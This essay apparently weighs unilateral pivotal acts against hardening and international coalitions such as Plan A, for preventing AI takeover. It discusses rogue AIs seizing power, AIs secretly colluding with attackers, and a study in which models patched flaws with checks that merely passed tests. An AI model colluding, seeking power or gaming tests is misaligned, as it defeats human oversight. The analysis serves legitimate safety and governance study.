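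Tom Davidson was more hopeful about bargains between people and AIs. He argued that if even one group of AIs teamed up with people, it could expose the rest. He added that people can make credible promises through courts and contracts, whereas AIs planning to break the law have less reason to trust one another. Finnveden accepted some of this but thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer an AI a large share of future resources, even if the offer would prevent a takeover.

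No experiment has tested how superintelligences would bargain, so this disagreement rests mostly on intuition. But hardening requires at least one capable AI that isn't secretly helping the attacker, and slow construction only gives people longer to find or build one. Kokotajlo thinks they may not have even that time. He expects the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months, so the developer with the trustworthy system could fall too far behind to protect anyone.

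### Armour, police and armies

Buterin says he would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves. Kokotajlo agrees when people have the choice, but points out that they often don't. For example, society deals with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone enough body armour isn't feasible. With superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any time are aligned, though it might be acceptable if weaker ones aren't.

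He also thinks passive protection has a limit. Even if France made its power grid and networks secure against a superintelligent hacker, it would still have to defeat the robots and drones that factories in the United States and China had been making for years. So hardening may protect a country early in a hostile build-up, when the attacker depends on hacking, disease or deception. Unless somebody stops the factories before the build-up is complete, the country will also need forces of its own.

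Finnveden suggested that a government could keep its own army from becoming such a threat by having AIs from several companies run different units. Kokotajlo thought the United States could do this but wouldn't, because it would lose time in the race with China and would already trust the leading company's AI.

Attackers can also choose where to attack. If a hundred vital systems each have an independent 99% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. A defender who must protect every system faces the same difficulty as a lone developer who must reach every rival project. The difficulty is smaller where each gap does little harm, as when one building without air filters makes an epidemic slightly worse. In a power grid, however, one unprotected control system might let an attacker black out a city. Hardening therefore suits epidemics better than power grids,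 unless engineers also build the grid so that one failure can't spread.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people build defences in time. He had not read Buterin's essay when he asked its sympathisers where he could find an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast defences. These examples count against assuming that people will use a delay to build defences, although a government facing visible robot factories might take more interest.

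### Reducing the risk in small steps

A friendly AI could provide more than defences against attack. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided because aligned AIs can shorten the dangerous period in several smaller ways. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger of unaligned AI convincingly enough that people act on it, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

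"Free energy" here presumably means easy opportunities that nobody has taken yet. If a badly protected data centre would give a rogue AI a million chips, somebody can secure it first. If a new manufacturing method would let its inventor grow ten times as fast as everyone else, many firms can adopt it before a rogue AI does. Each of these steps leaves the next AI with less to gain, and no single step has to be decisive.

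Christiano also thinks AI will provide useful help earlier than Yudkowsky expects. By the time an AI can design molecular nanotechnology, earlier systems will have done slightly less impressive things, and people will have used them for research. He expects AIs that can double the pace of AI research to be able to greatly speed up alignment research too. This doesn't guarantee safety, because the same AIs would also bring dangerous systems closer.

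Like other critics, Christiano thinks states would be right to see unilateral action as a threat to their existence. He concedes that persuading governments to restrict AI by ordinary political means would be an unusual success by historical standards. But he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives survival, and he says that preferring unilateral action would require extreme confidence about how governments behave.

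Christiano recommends smaller steps however quickly factories can be built, though the steps would have more time to work if construction took several years. He thinks the time between AI that only does research and a world full of killer robots under AI control could be less than a year. He also accepts that AIs might seize power abruptly, and Covid-19 lowered his confidence that humanity could handle it.

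A series of small improvements could still fail if one system began to grow much faster than everything around it. Half-finished security might then make almost no difference. People who favour gradual improvement need enough of it in place before that happens, or some way to stop the system when it does.

### How fast the risk has to fall

A single successful act would end the danger at once, whereas gradual hardening leaves some risk every year, and the yearly risks add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year. If it stays at 2%, the total over 20 years is

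**1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%**

and over 50 years it is 64%. Now suppose that better defences reduce the yearly risk by a fifth each year, to 1.6%, then 1.28% and so on. The total over all time is then only about 10%. If r is the first year's risk and f the fraction by which it falls each year, the total is roughly r/f, as long as the result is small. Here that is 0.02/0.2, or 10%.

| Yearly fall in a 2% risk | Total over 20 years | Total over all time |
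|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 100% |
| 5% | 23% | 33% |
| 10% | 16% | 18% |
| 20% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% |

A risk that falls by 5% a year adds up, over all time, to the same danger as 20 years at its starting level. Delay increases the total. If the annual risk stays at 2% for five years while people make and install defences, and then falls by a fifth each year, the total is 18%, compared with 10% if the fall begins without that delay. Without any hardening, the risk would probably rise because attackers' AI keeps improving, so defences have to outpace that improvement before the risk falls at all.

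The same figures give a rough comparison with a pivotal act. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability p and that success removes all the risk. A failure has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, perhaps through a war or a badly aligned AI. Otherwise it leaves the world with the total risk R that it would have faced anyway. Attempting the act then carries a total risk of

**(1 − p) × (0.2 + 0.8R)**

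If the yearly risk stays at 2% for 20 years, the total risk R is 33%, and the attempt is the safer choice when its chance of success, p, is above 29%. If hardening cuts the yearly risk by a fifth each year, p has to be above about 65%. Slow construction lowers p, so it makes the attempt riskier in both cases. But a reader who thinks hardening will achieve almost nothing could still prefer a lone act with a one-in-three chance of success.

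The comparison favors the lone act by assuming that a failed attempt leaves everybody as willing to cooperate as before. It also somewhat understates the case for the act, because a developer could support hardening for several years and attempt the act only if the risk wasn't falling. The drawback of that mixed plan is that the developer has to keep the intention to act, and perhaps the factories, in the meantime.

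### Software security as an early test

Software ought to be one of the easiest things to harden, because a fix is very easy to copy. Buterin expects defence to win there eventually, because once developers have AI that finds flaws as well as any attacker's, they can run it on every program before release, leaving attackers little to exploit. He admits that most security experts are less optimistic, and that an attacker who alone had such an AI would find many flaws at first. He also argues that if a hundred million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code for vital systems, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes.

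AI has become good at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 flaws published in 2026 by 9 November. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) puts the number recorded by mid-November above 100,000. The two counts probably follow slightly different rules.

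Repairing the flaws is slower. The best public figures come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Anthropic's models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The count on 2 November was as follows.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the AI found | 37,966 |
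| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by the maintainers | 629 |

The figures look worse in the ledger where the company lists findings one by one. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, and 193 as still to be reported. Between early September and early November, total findings grew by nearly 12,000, while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

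Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why the two counts of repairs differ. The count of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report, while the count of 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them by the first count and about 4% by the second. Cornelißen also notes that neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft quietly repair in their own products, and that VulnCheck, whose researcher compiled the critical review, sells data on software flaws.

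Some of the reports needed no repair. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, published 34 reports he had received from Anthropic. He judged that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Another 1,654 entries in the ledger were duplicates. VulnCheck suspects that other people often find and fix a flaw while Anthropic's report is waiting, which would benefit the software's users even though it would hurt the project's record. If so, attackers could also find the same flaws during the wait.

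People are the bottleneck at most stages. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and it said human capacity was holding it back. The volunteers who maintain much open-source software have to read each report, repair the code and make sure nothing else breaks. Users then have to install the new version, which may take much longer.

AI could take over more of the repair work, but an experiment from earlier in 2026 was discouraging. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and left the program's other behaviour unchanged. Few repairs met that standard. The models often protected only some of the vulnerable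 code, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. However, the researchers had chosen hard cases, and the success rate has probably risen since then because OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models.

Other parts of the software industry are coping better. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, repaired more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of discoveries. Clubic reported that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, but at a constant share, the number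 of exploited flaws would still double if the total number of flaws doubled.

Later that month, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combine publicly available hacking tools with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to other models. This complicates Buterin's argument that hostility to open models is becoming riskier because wide access keeps one actor from getting too far ahead. The same access helps criminals attack organisations that haven't begun to use AI for defence. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defensive systems aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

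The NCSC said, however, that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were novel and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attackers' tools were also noisy and so easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier. In these cases, the defenders could do what was needed without an AI as good as the attacker's: install updates, protect their passwords and close forgotten entry points, as security experts have advised for years.

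So far, AI has greatly sped up the search for software flaws, while review, repair and installation still depend largely on people. Defenders have to wait for these slower steps, much as a developer with a finished design has to wait for parts. They can at least send a software repair to a million computers in a day, but each air filter has to be manufactured, and somebody has to install it and remember to change it.

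## Coalitions of developers and states

Air filters, robots and power stations all depend on factories that belong to many different owners. A developer acting alone has to buy from those owners, deceive them or take their factories by force. A coalition that includes the owners would find it much easier to get what it needs.

Control over land, supplies and lawful force is also divided among many parties. Chipmakers depend on ASML's machines, local officials issue building permits, and only a state may lawfully send armed people into somebody else's data centre. A developer could do without most of these parties' cooperation if a decisive act took a weekend, but if it takes four years, any of them can withdraw partway through, so the developer needs their continued agreement.

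A long build-up also gives people time to negotiate. If the main governments had a 10% chance of reaching a deal in any given year, their chance over four years would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. These figures are invented, and the chance would be lower if governments delayed talks, as they may if they see no deadline. A rival's AI may also become more dangerous while they talk.

### Critch's pivotal process

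Andrew Critch calls his alternative a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions reach the result of a pivotal act through many actions. His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is an "AI immune system" that makes the whole internet far more secure and uses a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. The system would come from a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, and from a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it. Critch asks readers to assume that the system would make the world safe enough, because his subject is how people would bring it about.

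He thinks the process is safer than a unilateral act because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thinks it is easier, since it causes less alarm and doesn't require a laboratory staffed by people willing to attack other companies. He does not predict that humanity will manage it.

Slow construction strengthens his case. Every emitter needs a site, a power supply and guards. A lone company would need thousands of permissions, many from governments with good reason to refuse, while a government could install emitters on its own land as a fairly ordinary public works project. A half-finished network would also give some protection, whereas half a swarm of GPU-melting machines would give none. A rogue AI could still move to the countries without emitters, however.

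Yudkowsky thought Critch's plan sounded milder than burning all GPUs only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Another commenter asked what a system in the United States would do about a rogue AI in China, since a device that fires a pulse at a distant target is close to being a missile. That problem would mostly go away if China had joined the coalition and controlled the emitters on its own soil. Otherwise, the coalition would have to leave China uncovered or risk a war.

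One LessWrong commenter rejected the contrast between acts and processes, writing that "there is nothing inherently unilateral about pivotal acts". On this view, a government-backed moratorium that lasted long enough to help would itself be a pivotal act, and AIs built for limited tasks could help enforce it. Their opponent still called such acts unilateral, because superhuman enforcement tools would surprise nearly everyone with power. Slow construction makes such surprise much harder to achieve, whoever builds the tools.

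### The odds of acting alone and acting together

In the 2022 thread, the alignment researcher John Wentworth commented that he thought a unilateral act was far more achievable than joint action. He estimated that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude".

That is a strong claim, because two orders of magnitude is a factor of a hundred. Even if a lone act were certain to work, joint action could have at most a 1% chance of working. If the lone act had a 20% chance, joint action could have at most a 0.2% chance.

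Wentworth's evidence was that governments had not banned gain-of-function research on viruses, although people had plenty of ideas for regulating it and had seen frightening demonstrations. That research also lacks AI's enormous commercial rewards. Yudkowsky challenged Critch's side to get gain-of-function research banned first, which he said should be "vastly simpler" than reaching an agreement on AI. If they succeeded, he would be ready to discuss such an agreement.

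The comparison is a fair warning, though it has weaknesses. One participant vaguely recalled that leading biosecurity specialists had not made a ban a priority because they saw easier ways to reduce the danger. Another suggested that states might react more strongly to an AI that could overthrow governments, because it would threaten the states themselves. A third replied that Covid-19 had severely strained states too. But governments have understood for centuries the kind of threat posed by a private company with a growing stock of robots that could serve as soldiers, and a slow build-up would give them a long time to observe it.

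Slow construction therefore answers only the part of Wentworth's claim about how easy it is to act alone. Suppose he gave acting alone a 20% chance of working and joint action a 0.2% chance, and the need for factories cuts the first figure to 1%. Acting alone would then be five times as likely to work as joint action, down from a hundred times. It would still be more likely to work because the need for factories does not make governments better at agreeing.

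The choice then depends a good deal on the consequences of failure. Failed talks may still leave some inspectors, a few partial agreements and officials who know each other. A failed attempt to disable every other AI project may start a war, or at least leave a group of governments determined never to trust an AI developer again. One could perhaps ignore this difference with a hundredfold advantage, but it may well determine the choice if the advantage is fivefold.

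### MIRI's changed position

MIRI turned to seeking an international agreement in 2023, and its technical governance team has since drafted a possible one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to dangerous advances in AI that would leave people free to use today's safe applications. The agreement would also ban some research and set up several kinds of verification. The halt might last for decades.

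In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues write that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that better AI or new ways of developing AI could weaken the agreement. They also acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. This is close to Wentworth's complaint, but they have chosen the joint route anyway.

A LessWrong commenter changed their view in a similar way. They used to think mostly about one pivotal act, using an aligned AGI to copy human minds into fast software, but no longer consider AI-enabled pivotal acts the best way forward. They now favour international bans on dangerous technology and research to make people more capable of handling it. The person they were answering would consider less consensual options, but only if gentler methods had failed.

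These changes of mind are weak evidence for the argument from slow construction, because neither was based on it. MIRI thought that governments had become more likely to act, and the commenter had concluded that aligning an AI was too hard. But construction time matters to the other participant's fallback. The commenter who favours bans asked how anyone would know that the first approach had failed before it was too late to try something else. If the alternative requires three years of building factories, a developer would have to start three years before it was clear whether the first approach had failed, and its factories might ruin the talks.

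### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a coalition is Plan A, the deal between the United States and China in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of *AI 2040*, explains how the deal would work. The two countries don't trust each other, so each must be able to check that the other is complying.

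First, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is fairly easy, because few companies can design them and few factories can make them. Next, the governments track down existing chips, using sales records and the high power demand of large data centres. The planners estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of these chips. The governments move the chips they find to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing.

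The two countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the best human experts and put them to work on alignment under close guard. By about 2040, they might trust the results enough to go further. Other countries join in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

Plan A's most important provision for the argument from slow construction would confine AI-assisted industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor. An agreement about chips alone would still allow one country to become dominant through faster industrial growth. For example, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio between them would shift more than ninefold in America's favour over ten years (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3).

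Monitoring the zones may be harder than monitoring the data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to verify several kinds of agreement but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. Robots that can carry either boxes or rifles are devices of this kind. Inspectors could probably count the robots that leave a factory, but they may not be able to check what software each one runs a year later.

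Cheating is the obvious worry. Alexander reports that a country training a military AI on the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. The planners disagreed about this, and *Additional research for Plan A* describes their remaining uncertainty as substantial. Slow construction helps because a country that secretly built a superintelligence would still need machines, and the inspectors would be watching the places that produce them. It would not help much against a hidden AI that could do damage through software or a pathogen.

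### What would hold the deal together

Arms control agreements tend to decay. Alexander points out that START and its successor limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before breaking down, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A is therefore meant to be finished within a decade or two. It would also give each side the means to wreck the other's AI industry. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview with Kokotajlo and give the example of putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war.

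The planners call this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, and Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains why they need it. Chips would keep piling up while the two countries held AI capability down, so if the deal collapsed, somebody could use the whole stock at once and improve AI far faster than they could have without the deal. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 10%, and expects a shortage of chips to keep progress gradual, has much more to lose from such a jump than someone who already thinks disaster is 99% likely.

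Slow construction protects the agreement in its early years, but economic growth under the agreement could remove that protection. The AI Futures Project expects world output to grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months, even with the deal's limits on AI and robots. By the end of the decade, 1% of the world's output would be twice what the whole world produces today. A company or country that broke away by then might not need years to build the machines for a decisive act, because it could already own them.

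Critics also doubt that the two countries could run the deal from day to day. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, Chinese regulators approve a new training method that American regulators want to ban, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they reach a bargain. The critic argues that countries sign agreements to avoid such confrontations, and that they will hesitate to let a rival cripple their economy without knowing what steps would come first. One of the planners replied that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present one, and invited the critic to suggest a better procedure.

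The same critique questions whether China would want the deal. The planners think China would sign because it is behind in AI and fears falling further behind. The critique puts the American lead in AI at about eight months, but lists many industries in which China leads, including batteries, power plants, machine tools, and industrial and humanoid robots. If physical construction is slow, China's lead in these industries matters more than an eight-month lead in AI. Slow construction therefore weakens China's main reason to join, which is a problem for anyone who uses it as an argument for coalitions. The planner answered that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

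Friedman objects more broadly, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that Plan A assumes America can command its industry as China does and China will be as open to auditors as America is. Neither country has shown much sign of acquiring the other's strengths. Outside experts can tell a government what a company is doing, but they can't give it the legal authority to stop the company.

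### The agreements of 2026

The agreements governments and companies have actually made this year are much weaker. On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and describes the commitments as voluntary.

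The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. For now, though, American policy is still self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

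Broader agreements commit countries to less. In February, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. All the members of the G20 group of large economies later endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed text that favours light regulation and advises against creating new regulatory agencies. An agreement like Plan A would need inspectors and an agency to employ them.

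| Agreement | Members | Duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | None so far beyond reputation |
| New Delhi declaration | 86 countries and two international organisations | No concrete ones | None |
| Carolina Principles | G20 members | Light, sector-by-sector regulation | None |
| Plan A (proposed) | United States and China first, others later | Licensed data centres, capability ceiling, monitored industrial zones | Mutual inspection and destruction of data centres |

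None of the three existing agreements could do much about a build-up. The reported duties in the White House Accord concern AI models and how companies control them, so a signatory could probably build a robot factory without violating it. An outside auditor might still notice that a company was devoting its best AI to drone design, and that warning would shorten the response time. But the auditor couldn't close the factory, and the accord doesn't bind companies that haven't signed. A government would have to use its ordinary powers, as Washington did in June when it ordered Anthropic to restrict its new models.

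Relations between the United States and China, the two most important governments, are mixed. Brookings published *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* in 2026, but researchers at CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, note that the two countries have announced that they will resume their official dialogue on AI. A slow build-up would give that dialogue time to produce results, though it is still far from getting either country to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

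### When the coalition becomes the strongest power

A coalition strong enough to stop everyone else might also be able to rule them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a self-described work in progress, argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved quickly enough. A private company is the least likely builder to end up in that position, because its government has far more force and can take it over. A group of governments is harder to check, because it could control the entire chip supply chain and would have fewer enemies outside it.

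Every state that joins a coalition no longer counts toward the response time, R, just as a developer's own government stops counting when it joins the project. If all the states capable of stopping the coalition have joined, no outside state can stop it, however long construction takes. A coalition with more than half of world output may also be able to outgrow everybody else, which no company could do without extremely fast doubling. The case for coalitions therefore can't rest on their being unable to dominate, and they need internal checks that a lone developer would not have.

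Some coalitions are meant to gain a lead over other countries. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) urge democracies to build AI infrastructure together while they have "a narrow window to pull ahead". Such a coalition might prevent any one member from seizing control, but the countries falling behind it would have reason to regard it much as they would a hostile company.

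Forethought's note suggests several safeguards. Several governments should share control, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. Their arrangement should expire after a set number of years, because people will design a better one once they have AI to help them. Each country's share of the vote should be fixed in advance, since a country might otherwise outvote the rest by creating millions of digital citizens. The note favors a coalition of democracies over a global body, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power to the whole world. It presents these features as desirable if world government is a real possibility, but does not claim that they are best overall.

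In the LessWrong discussion of Plan A, one commenter was more pessimistic, arguing that for any plan that spreads power widely, there is another that is identical except that the organisations carrying it out keep the power. Those organisations, the commenter argued, would always have reason to choose the second plan. Plan A, for example, promises privacy for some uses of AI, but the governments could keep the monitoring equipment and drop the promise. Replying to the original critique, a planner conceded that the two governments might do this. He argued that Plan A at least leaves more companies in more countries with the best AI, and lets the public see far more of how they train it. He added that some past proposals from AI safety researchers had aimed to concentrate power, and that he considered the current plans of Anthropic and OpenAI no better.

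Forethought warns that countries left outside the coalition may steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack if they expect a world government that excludes them. It recommends giving them large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. A slow build-up gives these countries more time to attack, but it also makes the assurances easier to believe, because inspectors from outside the coalition could visit its factories every year and compare what the machines were making with what its members had promised.
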